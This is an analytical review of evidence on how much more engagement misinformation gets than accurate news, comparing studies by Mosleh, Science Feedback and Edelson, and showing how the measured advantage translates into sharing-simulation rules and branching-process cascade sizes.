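Most people who share a false claim presumably don't know that it is false. Chuai and Zhao point out that verification usually comes after a claim has spread, so early sharers must have responded to something they could see, such as its topic, wording or emotion, rather than to its falsity.

People seem to share false posts less when they learn the posts are false or think about their accuracy. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* compares posts that received a corrective note from other users with a weighted combination of similar posts, and reports sizable reductions in engagement after the note. Ugander cites psychology experiments in which encouraging people to consider accuracy before sharing reduced the spread of false news but not of real news. If falsity itself attracted people, both measures should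 have failed.

Falsity could still matter indirectly. Someone who invents a story can make it as surprising or infuriating as they like, while a reporter has to stick to what happened. Pröllochs and Feuerriegel note that people who write false rumours often design them to attract attention. On this view, the advantage comes from traits that are more common in false posts, and a true post with the same traits would do just as well.

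The results of a simulation can depend on whether false posts are given a higher sharing rate directly or through a trait such as outrage. Suppose 60% of false posts and 30% of accurate posts provoke outrage, and agents share 4% of the outrageous posts they see and 2% of the others. Agents would then share 3.2% of false posts and 2.6% of accurate ones on average, an engagement advantage of 1.23. A modeller could get the same averages by assigning those two rates directly, but popularity-based ranking would then favour false posts as a class. In the version with outrage, it would favour outrageous posts, including the accurate ones. The two models could also give different results for a countermeasure such as demoting outrageous posts, which would have no useful effect in the model without outrage.

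### Ambiguous claims

Many claims are neither plainly true nor plainly false. *Large-scale analysis of fact-checked stories on Twitter reveals graded effects of ambiguity* (Kauk, Kreysa and Schweinberger, 2025) examined whether such claims spread differently, using about 2 million tweets on 123 stories that Snopes or PolitiFact had checked. The main outcome was how often a story resurfaced, measured by the number of separate peaks in its daily tweet count. An earlier study by Shin and colleagues had found that false rumours resurfaced and true ones didn't, but it covered only 17 rumours.

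Kauk and colleagues gave each story a rating $x$ from −2 (false) to 2 (true) and fitted models of the form

$$\eta=\beta_0+\beta_1x+\beta_2x^2$$

where $\eta$ rises with the expected number of peaks. If only falsehood matters, the number of peaks should change steadily from one end of the scale to the other, and $\beta_1$ captures this. If only ambiguity matters, it should be highest in the middle, and $\beta_2$ captures that.

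The model with both ambiguity and falsehood effects fitted best, and was 13.76 times as likely as a model with neither. The model with only ambiguity was 6.6 times as likely as the one with only falsehood, and the falsehood effect was less stable in further checks. These ratios only compare models with each other, and even the best model explained less than 7% of the variation between stories. The study covers only the reappearance of stories with at least 3,000 tweets, so it doesn't estimate how likely someone is to share a claim.

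Ambiguous claims don't rank highest on other measures. In the data of Vosoughi and colleagues, only 21.1% of mixed cascades had a retweet, a smaller share than for true claims, but their average size was 15.9 users, between the averages for true and false cascades. A simulation with only two kinds of post has to leave mixed claims out or count them as true or false, and the choice changes the ratio of false to true cascade size. False cascades are 5.1 times the average size of true ones if mixed claims are left out, 4.5 times if they are counted as false, and 3.7 times if they are counted as true.

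## Evidence from rated news sources and accounts

Researchers rate websites and accounts so that they can study ordinary news as well as fact-checked claims, but their estimates of the engagement advantage differ widely. Mosleh and colleagues found in 2025 that links to the lowest-quality news sites got about 7% more engagement than links to the best ones. In March 2026 Science Feedback reported that low-credibility accounts on X got about ten times the engagement of credible accounts with the same number of followers. A simulation with an engagement advantage of 1.07 would behave very differently from one with an advantage of 10. Both figures could be roughly right, because the first compares links and the second compares accounts.

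### Comparing each user's posts with one another

Mosleh and colleagues collected nearly 11 million posts, mostly from January 2024, that linked to news sites. The posts came from X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. The researchers scored the links using Lin and colleagues' ratings of 11,520 domains, which run from 0 to 1, with Infowars near the bottom and Reuters near the top. They measured engagement as likes plus reshares.

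For each platform, they fitted a regression that amounts to

$$\log_{10}(E_{ij}+1)=\alpha_i+b\,q_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $E_{ij}$ is the engagement with post $j$ by user $i$, $q_{ij}$ is the quality score of the site it links to, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is whatever the model leaves unexplained. The baseline $\alpha_i$ captures everything about a user that stays the same from post to post, such as a large following. The coefficient $b$ therefore depends only on differences among each user's own posts.

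Across the seven platforms, $b$ was −0.011 (standard error 0.002), or −0.013 after adjustment for the political lean of the site. These numbers are hard to interpret directly because the researchers expressed every variable in standard deviations. If quality scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the worst and best sites are five standard deviations apart, and their log engagement differs by 0.055 standard deviations. If log engagement has a standard deviation of 0.5, that difference is 0.0275, so the worst sites get about 7% more engagement than the best ($10^{0.0275}\approx1.07$). The values 0.2 and 0.5 are guesses, but the result agrees with the 7% that Mosleh and colleagues report.

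The logarithm gives viral posts much less weight than a plain average would. The 7% therefore describes typical posts and is weaker evidence about the rare viral posts that make up much of what people see.

Lower-quality links did better on all seven platforms, including the left-leaning ones, whereas conservative news did better on conservative platforms and liberal news on liberal ones. A test of whether the size of the quality gap differs between platforms gave a p-value of 0.132 after adjustment for political lean and 0.044 without it, so the gap may vary somewhat around the 7% average.

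High-quality news still won far more engagement in total, because users post many more links to it. If they posted ten credible links for every low-quality one, a 7% lead per post would leave the low-quality links with less than a tenth of all engagement. Credible posts also draw more engagement in total in the X data behind *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*

Much of the engagement gap comes from a few famous newspapers and agencies. Links to Reuters and four big American newspapers, including the New York Times, drew comparatively little engagement. Mosleh and colleagues describe the pattern as underperformance by popular high-quality outlets more than overperformance by low-quality sites. The gap remained after they adjusted for paywalls. Perhaps followers have often already seen the big outlets' stories. A simulation that gives every accurate post the same low sharing rate would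 understate how much people share posts from local papers.

### User taste or the algorithm

Mosleh and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from what users like rather than from ranking algorithms. Their best evidence comes from Mastodon, where the gap was particularly strong even though posts appear in chronological order. They found a similar pattern when they compared posts within each channel on the messaging app Telegram.

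If engagement ranking produced the whole gap, Mastodon, whose feed is chronological, shouldn't have one. But Mastodon's users differ from X's, so we can't infer from the comparison how large the gap on X would be with a chronological feed. Exposure also varies in a chronological feed, because users still reshare posts. When people are slightly more willing to reshare a post, more people see it, and they add more likes and reshares.

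Of the seven platforms, only X had data on views. A user's lower-quality links also got more views there, but quality was only a fifth as strongly related to views as to engagement. Engagement equals views multiplied by engagement per view, so extra views can't account for most of the extra engagement, and the rest must come from higher engagement per view.

The fraction isn't exactly a fifth, because each coefficient is in standard deviations of its own outcome. If the standard deviation of log views is twice that of log engagement, exposure accounts for two-fifths of the gap and response for the other three-fifths. A difference that large is plausible, since many posts get no reactions while their views range widely.

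Links to low-quality news could get more engagement per view even if the average user had no preference for them. Mosleh and colleagues mention that X may limit the distribution of such links because some groups of users don't engage with them. The remaining viewers would be more receptive, which would raise engagement per view.

Mosleh and colleagues argue that their results can't reflect some users writing catchier text, because they compare each user's posts with that user's own baseline. That rules out differences between users, but not differences among one user's posts, and this problem affects Mastodon as much as X. Someone may add an angrier comment to an Infowars link than to a Reuters link, or may share New York Times stories out of habit and turn to a fringe site only when it has something extraordinary. Either would produce a gap in engagement even if readers paid no attention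 to the source.

There is therefore good evidence that the gap can exist without engagement ranking, but not that readers prefer unreliable sources as such. For a simulation, this favours having agents respond slightly differently to misinformation and letting the recommendation rule act on that difference. The evidence gives little support for building a preference for misinformation into the algorithm itself.

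### Accounts that repeatedly mislead

A European project called SIMODS led Science Feedback, a non-profit that checks scientific claims, to nearly the opposite conclusion. Its report *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (September 2025) covers posts from March and April 2025, and the next report mostly covers October 2025. Both look at Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok, X and YouTube in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain.

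The researchers combined two lists of accounts. Fact-checkers supplied one, naming accounts that they knew as frequent sources of misinformation or as trustworthy. For the other, the researchers searched for posts about the war in Ukraine, climate, health, migration and national politics, and took the 50 relevant accounts with the most views on each platform in each language. Fact-checkers then classed these accounts by their posts:

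- Low-credibility accounts had shared at least two posts with false or misleading information.
- High-credibility accounts had posted trustworthy, informative content at least 95% of the time.
- The remaining accounts, which often shared opinion, went into a category called "neither".

The main comparison excludes politicians and parties. One threshold is a number of posts and the other is a share of posts, so an account that publishes 300 posts in a month and gets two wrong meets both. The fact-checkers had to decide such cases themselves.

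The table gives the average interactions per post per 1,000 followers, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The ratios come from dividing these averages.

| Platform | Credible, spring 2025 | Low-credibility, spring 2025 | Ratio | Credible, October 2025 | Low-credibility, October 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 0.67 [0.62–0.70] | 6.6 [6.2–7.1] | 9.9 | 0.70 [0.66–0.76] | 8.0 [7.1–9.1] | 11.4 |
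| Facebook | 0.76 [0.71–0.82] | 5.6 [5.2–6.0] | 7.4 | 0.62 [0.61–0.64] | 4.8 [4.5–5.1] | 7.7 |
| Instagram | 9.0 [8.7–9.4] | 45.4 [34.3–60.0] | 5.0 | 4.3 [4.2–4.5] | 13.3 [12.1–14.5] | 3.1 |
| X | 2.6 [2.4–2.8] | 9.9 [9.2–10.7] | 3.8 | 1.26 [1.19–1.35] | 11.9 [11.3–12.6] | 9.4 |
| TikTok | 19.5 [16.7–22.2] | 39.2 [31.8–47.8] | 2.0 | 12.7 [11.4–14.8] | 27.0 [23.4–31.4] | 2.1 |
| LinkedIn | 29.2 [22.9–36.2] | 25.5 [5.8–58.1] | 0.9 | 1.6 [1.2–2.2] | 2.2 [1.8–2.6] | 1.4 |

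Low-credibility accounts had a clear lead on every platform except LinkedIn. Science Feedback's own rounded ratios differ somewhat from those in the table. It reports about 9 for Facebook and 4 for Instagram in October, and a rise on YouTube from about 8.5 to about 11. The YouTube rise looks smaller in the table partly because the later report gives the spring rate for low-credibility accounts as 5.5, while the earlier one gives 6.6.

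The confidence intervals are narrow, but a repeat of the study could find rates well outside them. The rate for credible accounts on Instagram fell from 9.0 to 4.3 in six months, though both intervals are less than one point wide. On LinkedIn it fell from 29.2 to 1.6, which Science Feedback attributes to having too few accounts in the spring. The intervals probably reflect the variation between posts but not the choice of accounts, which seems to matter more.

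### The jump on X

The most striking change is on X, where Science Feedback's estimate of the ratio rose from about 4 in the spring to about 10 in the later data. The ratio rose mostly because the rate for credible accounts halved, while the rate for low-credibility accounts rose by only a fifth, from 9.9 to 11.9.

The main reason was probably that the researchers compiled a new list of most-viewed accounts, so they were measuring different accounts. The average low-credibility account on X had 304,000 followers in the spring list but 115,000 in the later one, and small accounts tend to have higher engagement per follower. When Science Feedback followed the same accounts across both periods, the change in engagement did not differ by a statistically significant amount between the two groups. The timing also differed, because the researchers couldn't retrieve old enough posts on X and used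 posts from January 2026 for the most-viewed accounts.

Data on views support the same conclusion. In the spring, low-credibility accounts on X got about twice the views per post per follower of credible accounts and four to five times the interactions, which implies a response ratio of 2 to 2.5. In the later data, the headline ratio had more than doubled, but the response ratio, the closest measure of users' willingness to react, was still about 2. On TikTok, the implied response ratio was about 1 in both measurements.

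### Accounts of similar size

Science Feedback tested whether account size explains the gap by splitting the low-credibility accounts on each platform into four bands by number of followers and applying the same limits to the credible accounts. LinkedIn had only enough variation for two bands. Dividing the October averages gives these ratios:

| Platform | All accounts | Smallest band | Second band | Third band | Largest band |
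|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 11.4 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Facebook | 7.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Instagram | 3.1 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| X | 9.4 | 2.8 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 28.5 |
| TikTok | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| LinkedIn | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | – | – |

Science Feedback concludes that the results are generally unchanged. The direction of the advantage does hold on four platforms, but its size changes much more. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* states that a low-credibility YouTube account gets around eleven times the interactions of a credible one of comparable size, but the ratio is no higher than 6.6 in any of the four size bands and is below 3 among the larger channels. On TikTok the advantage disappears in three of the four bands.

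On LinkedIn, low-credibility accounts have a slightly higher engagement rate overall, but credible accounts have a higher rate in both follower bands, and the confidence intervals don't overlap in either. The overall figure is misleading because the low-credibility accounts average about 5,000 followers and the credible ones about 249,000, so it mostly compares small accounts with large ones.

On X, the ratio is lowest among small accounts and reaches 28.5 among the largest, where credible accounts have a very low rate. A few big news organisations that post links around the clock could produce this figure. A single ratio for X is therefore a poor summary, even of the accounts in the study.

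### Who counts as the comparison group

The "neither" accounts, which aren't news organisations or repeat spreaders of misinformation, averaged 18.1 interactions per post per 1,000 followers on X in the later data, against 11.9 for low-credibility accounts. They also led on Instagram (16.8 against 13.3), TikTok (38.2 against 27.0) and LinkedIn (9.6 against 2.2). Low-credibility accounts led them only on Facebook (4.8 against 1.4) and YouTube (8.0 against 3.0).

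Measured against these accounts, the engagement advantage on X is about 0.66, not 10. The spring data support Science Feedback's interpretation better, with low-credibility accounts at 9.9 on X and the "neither" group at 7.2. Still, a good part of what it calls the "misinformation premium" seems to be a gap between news organisations and other accounts. Mosleh and colleagues' finding about famous newspapers is consistent with this.

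The way accounts were selected probably widens the gap further. A national broadcaster can be among the 50 most-viewed accounts in an ordinary month, but an account with 20,000 followers can do so only if its posts spread unusually far, so its engagement per follower is probably high too. Low-credibility accounts were smaller on average, so this filter would favour them in the comparison. Science Feedback found broadly consistent results with the fact-checkers' list, but this only partly eases the concern, because fact-checkers are also more likely to know accounts whose posts spread far.

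Science Feedback's earlier study, *An unfair (algorithmic?) advantage*, follows 195 accounts belonging to websites with very high or very low credibility scores in six EU countries, from January to mid-June 2024. It did not choose accounts by their views. Low-credibility accounts got 3.2 times the engagement per post per follower on Facebook and 2.3 times on Instagram. On YouTube they got 1.4 times the views, compared with about three and five times in the 2025 measurements. The studies also differ in year, countries and accounts, so the selection method may explain only part of the gap. The advantage varied by topic, with the Facebook ratio rising to 7.5 for posts about the EU or its elections.

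In that study, Science Feedback listed several possible causes, including account size, more active audiences and recommendation systems that put engagement above credibility. It argued that platforms bear responsibility in any case, because their algorithms decide most of what people see. A YouTube executive said in 2018 that recommendations produced more than 70% of views. The argument is reasonable for a regulator, but a modeller has to know whether to build a gap into the agents or the feed. The SIMODS reports go further and treat the premium as an indicator of algorithmic amplification, but they don't compare it with a chronological or random feed.

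### The same dispute on Facebook in 2020

Disagreement over which denominator to use goes back at least to Edelson and colleagues, who found that misinformation pages got less total engagement than other news pages but six times as much per post. They labelled a page as misinformation if either of two rating services, NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, described its publisher with terms such as "conspiracy" or "fake news".

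Unlike in Europe, the misinformation pages usually had more followers than other pages. On the far left, for example, their median was 1.1 million followers, compared with 248,000 for other pages. Their sixfold lead in engagement per post therefore partly reflects larger audiences, and dividing by followers shrinks it. In the SIMODS data, where low-credibility accounts are smaller, dividing by followers increases their lead.

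Engagement with misinformation also differed greatly between political groups. On the far right, 109 misinformation pages collected 1.23 billion interactions, or 68% of all engagement with far-right news pages. The far right was the only group in which misinformation pages received most of the engagement. Edelson said in the GPB broadcast that far-right misinformation pages had an almost twofold lead in engagement per follower in the team's early results, and suggested that users elsewhere may find such sources less credible. The later paper's results are less clear-cut, but the differences between groups are a reason to doubt that misinformation appeals equally to every audience.

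The format of the posts is another possible cause. Photo posts brought in 73.5% of the engagement with far-left misinformation pages but only 17.6% of the engagement with other far-left pages. Edelson and colleagues averaged over all posts in their per-post comparison, so they didn't separate the effect of pictures from the effect of unreliable content.

### How 7% and tenfold fit together

Suppose a commentator with 10,000 followers shares links to both credible and low-quality sites. The links to credible sites average 100 engagements, and those to low-quality sites average 107. A newspaper with a million followers posts its own stories, which average 1,000 engagements.

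Comparing the commentator's posts with one another, as Mosleh and colleagues do, gives a ratio of 1.07. Science Feedback's measure compares the commentator with the newspaper. Per 1,000 followers, the commentator gets 10.7 engagements on a low-quality link and the newspaper gets 1, a ratio of 10.7. If the commentator stopped linking to low-quality sites, the ratio would still be 10. Nearly all of the larger ratio therefore comes from who is posting, and the low-quality links raise it by only 7%.

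The SIMODS data don't show how closely the real accounts match this example. The size bands and the "neither" accounts suggest that the example captures much of the difference on X, TikTok and LinkedIn, but less of it on Facebook, where low-credibility accounts led in every size band and were well ahead of the "neither" group.

The estimates also differ for other reasons. Science Feedback averages raw rates, so a few viral posts from small accounts can raise its result a great deal. Mosleh and colleagues use logarithms, which reduce the effect of such posts. The SIMODS search terms come from topics with a lot of misinformation, and its low-credibility accounts have posted false claims, whereas Mosleh and colleagues cover every kind of news and rate only the website.

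For that last reason, 1.07 may understate the effect of falsehood. Broniatowski and colleagues found false claims in about 20% of posts linking to "not credible" sites and 5% of posts linking to more credible ones. Suppose that falsehood is the only thing that affects engagement and adds a fraction $a$ to it. The ratio between the two groups is then

$$\frac{1+0.20a}{1+0.05a}=1.07$$

which gives $a\approx0.48$, so a false post would get about 1.5 times the engagement of an accurate one. If half the posts in the low-quality group were false, the answer would be about 1.16. The assumption is certainly wrong, since outlets differ in many other ways, and the 20% and 5% come from posts about COVID-19. But a modeller whose "false" posts are individually false has some grounds for a value above 1.07. One whose posts merely link to unreliable sites does not.

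The estimates suit different purposes in a simulation:

| Estimate | What it compares | Good use | Poor use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 (Mosleh and colleagues) | One user's links to the worst and best sites | How readily agents react to links from unreliable sites | Accounts that post only misinformation, or platforms outside the data, such as Facebook and TikTok |
| About 2 on X (Science Feedback) | Interactions per view for low-credibility and credible accounts | A high value for the difference in response | The effect of falsehood alone |
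| About 10 on X (Science Feedback) | Interactions per post per follower for the same accounts | Checking a simulation that includes similar accounts | The probability that an agent shares a post |
| 6.1 (Edelson and colleagues) | The average Facebook post by each group of publishers in 2020 | Checking engagement per post with similar page sizes | Any claim about users' preferences |

These studies support making agents about 1.07 to 2 times as likely to engage with misinformation as with other posts they see. The ratio of 1.53 for getting at least one retweet in Vosoughi and colleagues' data is within that range. Engagement totals include reactions from people who saw a post because someone reshared it, so the difference per viewing could be even smaller. None of this evidence justifies making agents ten times as likely to share misinformation.

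## Writing the advantage into a model of sharing

Once a modeller has chosen a value for the engagement advantage, they have to build it into a rule in the simulation. The five main ways of doing this can give very different results for the same measured advantage.

### What "infected" means for a post

Most models of sharing use terms from epidemiology. In the standard disease model, a susceptible person can catch the disease, an infected person can pass it on, and a recovered person can do neither. Some versions add an exposed state for people who have caught the disease but can't yet pass it on.

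When epidemic models are applied to posts, the modeller chooses what terms such as "exposed" and "infected" mean. In the model by Jakobsen and colleagues, an agent becomes exposed when it encounters fake content and infected when it engages with it. After 40 time steps, the agent may return to the susceptible or exposed state, depending on whether its feed contains misinformation. In the model by Gausen and colleagues, an infected agent believes the story, and deniers and former believers have separate states. *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter* (Gleeson, Onaga and colleagues, 2020) uses "infected" for anyone who tweets or retweets a message, whatever they think of it.

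An infection rate of 40% would therefore mean something different in each model. In Jakobsen and colleagues' model, it would mean that 40% of agents had recently engaged with at least one fake post, whether they had engaged with one or thirty. Their infection rate has no counterpart for accurate news, so it could rise simply because agents engaged more with all posts.

To work out the size of a cascade, a modeller should count a user as infected only if they reshare the post. Without a recommendation algorithm, a like or a change of belief doesn't show the post to anyone new.

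### Raising the probability of sharing

The simplest option is to make agents more likely to share a false post when they see one. If $p_T$ is the probability that an agent shares an accurate post it sees, and $m$ is the advantage, the rule for false posts is

$$p_F=m\,p_T$$

The best evidence for this rule is the finding in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* that true and false cascades of the same size have nearly the same shape. Other evidence suggests that a single multiplier is too simple. *Network Inference from a Mixture of Diffusion Models for Fake News Mitigation* (2020) reports that fake cascades had longer average delays between posts than true ones and broke into more disconnected pieces relative to their number of posts. Raising $p$ wouldn't obviously produce either difference.

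Gausen and colleagues used this option when they fitted their model to two stories about COVID-19. The infection probability was 0.01 for a fake story about a stolen bioweapon and 0.0035 for a true one titled "What is COVID-19?", a ratio of 2.9. This is a poor estimate of the engagement advantage because they also tuned the other parameters separately for each story. For the fake story, deniers were five times as likely to win over a neighbour (0.1 against 0.02), and 4% of agents were infected at the start instead of 0.5%. A high infection probability with strong denial can produce nearly the same curve as a lower infection probability with weak denial. The comparison also uses only one story of each kind, and an explainer is not a typical competitor for a conspiracy theory.

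### Giving false posts a head start

A second option leaves the agents' preferences alone and gives false posts a higher score when they first appear:

$$s_F(0)=m\,s_T(0)$$

Jakobsen and colleagues give fake news a higher starting value (1.5) than real news (1.0). The evidence for this choice would be early engagement counts, which are scarce.

In Jakobsen and colleagues' model, a post's score affects whether an agent shares it. The score multiplies the agent's interest in the topic and the agent's credibility, up to a limit of 1.5. The head start therefore raises the probability of sharing under any feed algorithm, even a random one, where it should have no effect if only the feed used the score. To isolate the effect of the head start, a modeller would have to take the score out of the sharing rule.

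How long a head start lasts depends on how quickly real reactions outweigh it. If both scores decay at the same rate and nobody reacts, the ratio stays at 1.5 indefinitely. If each reaction adds 1 and both posts quickly receive ten, the scores are 11.5 and 11, and the ratio is only 1.05.

### Separating appeal from quality

In the third option, each post has a quality, such as its accuracy, and a separate appeal that determines how readily people share it. Lou, Flammini and Menczer (2019) built such a model to study fake accounts in *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas*. They called appeal "fitness" and set it equal to quality for human posts but not for bot posts. A later version by Truong, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Vulnerabilities of the Online Public Square to Adversarial Manipulation Tactics*, makes appeal and quality independent for ordinary accounts too.

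In the later version, each agent's feed holds the 15 most recent posts from the accounts it follows. When the agent reshares, it picks post $i$ with probability

$$P(i)=\frac{a_i\,e_i\,r_i}{\sum_j a_j\,e_j\,r_j}$$

where $a_i$ is the post's appeal, $e_i$ is the number of times the agent's friends have shared it, and $r_i$ falls as the post ages. This suits the evidence on outrage, in which links that provoked more of it spread further whether or not the source was trustworthy.

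Truong and colleagues draw the appeal of ordinary posts from the distribution $5(1-a)^4$ on the interval from 0 to 1, which has a mean of 1/6. A post from a bad actor has the maximum appeal of 1 with probability $\phi$, and otherwise draws from the same distribution. Its average appeal relative to an ordinary post is therefore

$$\frac{\phi+(1-\phi)/6}{1/6}=1+5\phi$$

The average advantage is 1.5 when $\phi$ is 0.1, 2 when it is 0.2, and 6 when it is 1, the highest value that Truong and colleagues test. If appeal corresponds roughly to engagement per view, measurements from real platforms support only the bottom fifth of the range they explore.

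An advantage of 1.5 produced this way is also less evenly distributed than a multiplier of 1.5 on every false post. One in ten of the bad actors' posts is irresistible and the rest are ordinary, so most of the spread comes from a few posts. This is arguably more realistic, since a few very large cascades account for most of the gap between true and false claims in the Twitter data.

Posts also compete under this rule. Suppose a feed holds 15 posts that differ only in appeal, and five are false with 1.5 times the appeal of the rest. The agent picks each false post with probability 8.6% and each accurate one with probability 5.7%, compared with 6.7% for every post if all were equally appealing. False posts therefore take shares from accurate ones, whereas a multiplier on $p$ leaves accurate posts unaffected and increases total sharing. Competition is the better assumption if people reshare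 a fairly fixed number of posts per day.

### Making some users more susceptible

Perhaps only some people respond more to misinformation. A model can then give each user $u$ a susceptibility $v_u$:

$$p_{u,F}=v_u\,p_T$$

The evidence for this includes the large differences between political groups on Facebook in 2020. Truong and colleagues mention that conservative users in the United States are more likely to share low-credibility content, and they list the similarity of their agents as a limitation. Their data include a misinformation score for each account (the fraction of its posts that link to low-credibility sources), but they use it only to decide which accounts bad actors target. An agent with a high score shares no more readily than any other. Jakobsen and colleagues vary the agents, giving bots higher "naivety" than regular users and influencers.

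With this option, false posts can spread further even if the average user has no preference for them. Suppose 100 people see each share, and everyone shares 0.5% of the accurate posts they see. One user in ten shares 1.4% of the false posts they see and the others share 0.4%, which also averages 0.5%. If viewers are a random mix of users, a share of either kind of post leads to 0.5 further shares on average.

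Now suppose that susceptible users mostly follow one another, so that half of the people who see their shares are susceptible too. A false post in this group leads to 50 × 0.014 + 50 × 0.004 = 0.9 further shares, while an accurate post still leads to 0.5. Average sharing rates in a survey would show no engagement advantage, but false posts would form much larger cascades. A modeller who uses this option therefore has to represent accurately both who follows whom and how much susceptibility varies.

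### Changing the mix of reactions

Misinformation can also draw a different combination of reactions without drawing more of them. If a platform shows post $i$ to $E_i$ viewers and each gives a reaction of type $r$ with probability $p_{i,r}$, the expected count is

$$\mu_{i,r}=E_i\,p_{i,r}$$

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* uses this rule for replies, retweets, likes and quotes. In its data from X, replies made up 33.0% of the engagement with low-credibility posts and 46.4% of the engagement with high-credibility posts that had the same total engagement.

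For two posts with 1,000 reactions each, that means 330 replies and 670 other reactions (likes, retweets and quotes) for the low-credibility post, and 464 replies and 536 other reactions for the credible post. The low-credibility post has 29% fewer replies and 25% more of the other reactions. A feed that ranks by total engagement would rank the two posts equally. A feed that counts only likes and retweets would probably rank the low-credibility post higher, and one that gives replies enough weight would rank the credible post higher. A simulation with only one kind of engagement can't represent these differences.

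### Cascade size without a recommendation algorithm

A model without feed ranking gives a baseline for judging how much an engagement advantage should matter. It treats a cascade as a branching process. *The impact of effective participation in stopping misinformation* (2023) represents each infected person as a particle and the people they infect as its offspring.

Suppose every share of a post has $k$ viewers, and each viewer independently shares it with probability $p$. One share then causes an average of

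$$R=kp$$

further shares. The original post causes $R$ shares, each of those causes $R$ more, and so on, so the expected number in generation $n$ is $R^n$. Adding up the generations gives the mean cascade size, including the original post:

$$S=1+R+R^2+R^3+\dots=\frac{1}{1-R}\qquad\text{for }R<1$$

If $R$ is 1 or more, the sum has no limit.

With 100 viewers per share and a sharing probability of 0.5%, accurate news has $R=0.5$ and a mean cascade size of 2. If the probability is 0.6%, $R$ is 0.6 and the mean size is 2.5. The table shows what happens when false posts are 1.07, 1.5 or 1.7 times as likely to be shared.

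| $R$ for accurate news | Accurate news | False, × 1.07 | False, × 1.5 | False, × 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.15 | 4 | 6.67 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 2.79 | 10 | No limit |

Accurate news has similar mean cascade sizes in both rows, but an advantage of 1.5 doubles the mean for false posts in the first row and quadruples it in the second. With an advantage of 1.7, false posts in the second row have $R=1.02$, so their mean cascade size has no limit.

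A small percentage increase in $R$ raises the mean cascade size by about $R/(1-R)$ times that percentage. A 1% increase in the sharing probability adds about 0.1% to the mean size at $R=0.1$, 1% at $R=0.5$, and 9% at $R=0.9$. The same engagement advantage therefore has a much larger effect near the threshold of 1 than far below it, so the value of $R$ for accurate news deserves as much care as the advantage itself.

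A false post can die out even when the expected cascade size has no limit. If the number of further shares follows a Poisson distribution, about 96% of cascades with $R=1.02$ die out, and the other 4% grow until they run out of people. Chance also has a large effect below the threshold. At $R=0.9$, the mean size is 10 but the standard deviation is about 30, so the average of ten cascades has a standard error almost as large as the mean.

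### Measured reproduction numbers

Real reproduction numbers are mostly below 1, but they cover nearly the whole range over which an advantage's effect grows from negligible to explosive. Gleeson and colleagues rebuilt retweet cascades from two sets of Twitter data and measured the average number of retweets each retweet caused. It was 0.46 for tweets about Ireland's 2015 referendum on same-sex marriage and 0.90 for tweets containing links from October 2010. The second figure is probably too high for a typical post because the sampling favoured popular links. Both datasets also leave out tweets that nobody retweeted.

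Including those tweets greatly lowers the estimate. Li, Cranmer and colleagues (2019), in *Infectivity enhances prediction of viral cascades in Twitter*, analysed 12.1 million tweets with hashtags, of which 1.7 million were retweets. This rate of 0.14 retweets per tweet implies a mean cascade size of 1.16 tweets. Multiplying the rate by an advantage of 1.5 would raise the mean only to 1.27.

Luo, Hu and Sun (2026), in *Characterizing Information Propagation in Social Media with Branching Processes*, show that estimates from a single dataset can depend heavily on the method. For Weibo posts about a Chinese talent show, they found an average of 0.685 further shares per share between the 6th and 28th generations, but 0.246 when they averaged over all the reshares in the data. If accurate news had the first value, an advantage of 1.5 would push false news just past the threshold of 1. If it had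 the second, the same advantage would raise the mean cascade size from 1.33 to 1.58.

The two figures probably differ because some posts are more infectious than others. Only unusually infectious posts survive to the 6th generation, so data from later generations reveal little about the rest. Li and colleagues estimate that the most infectious tweets are more than eight times as likely to be retweeted as the average one. In their model, the average tweet was far below the threshold and the most infectious were slightly above it.

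This variation increases the effect of a small advantage. Suppose half of all accurate posts have $R=0.1$ and half have $R=0.9$. The average $R$ is 0.5, but the posts with $R=0.9$ have a mean cascade size of 10, which raises the overall mean to 5.6, compared with 2 if every post had $R=0.5$. If false posts have 1.07 times the sharing probability, their more infectious half averages 27 and the overall mean is 14. The 7% advantage makes the mean false cascade 2.5 times as large as the mean accurate one. If every accurate post had $R=0.5$, the same advantage would increase the mean by less than 8%. A simulation that gives all accurate posts one sharing probability and all false posts another leaves out this effect.

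### Engagement ratios are not sharing ratios

The multipliers in the table are only illustrations, because none of them is a ratio of sharing probabilities. The 1.07 is a ratio of engagement counts from Mosleh and colleagues, the 1.7 is an odds ratio for retweets, and the 1.5 is a starting score.

How far engagement counts overstate the difference in sharing depends on $R$. If viewers are $m$ times as likely to give every kind of reaction to a false post, total engagement rises by the factor

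$$m\times\frac{1-R}{1-mR}$$

The first part is the stronger response per view, and the second is the growth in the cascade. An $m$ of 1.034 is enough to raise total engagement by 7% when $R$ is 0.5, and an $m$ of 1.007 is enough when $R$ is 0.9. Setting $m$ to 1.07 in a network where posts spread through reshares would therefore produce a larger engagement gap than the one in the data.

The error is much worse with ratios of cascade size. In the Twitter data on fact-checked claims, false cascades averaged 42.7 users and true ones 8.3, a ratio of 5.1. A finished cascade of $n$ posts contains $n-1$ reshares, so the average number of reshares per post is $1-1/S$, where $S$ is the average cascade size. This is 0.977 for the false cascades and 0.880 for the true ones, a ratio of 1.11. That is only a rough estimate of the sharing ratio, since false posts may have had more viewers per share and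 a few huge cascades dominate the average. But a modeller who made agents 5.1 times as likely to share false claims would be applying a ratio of final cascade sizes to each sharing decision.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula $R=kp$ assumes that each share brings $k$ new viewers. In practice, people who follow one another have many of the same followers, and people rarely reshare the same post twice. *Information Cascades in Feed-based Networks of Users with Limited Attention* (2015) estimated that recipients got an average of about 1.1 copies of #bestbuds, 1.8 of #Superbowl and 12.1 of #GoHawks. The paper calls this average a branching factor, but it measures repetition and isn't comparable to $R$.

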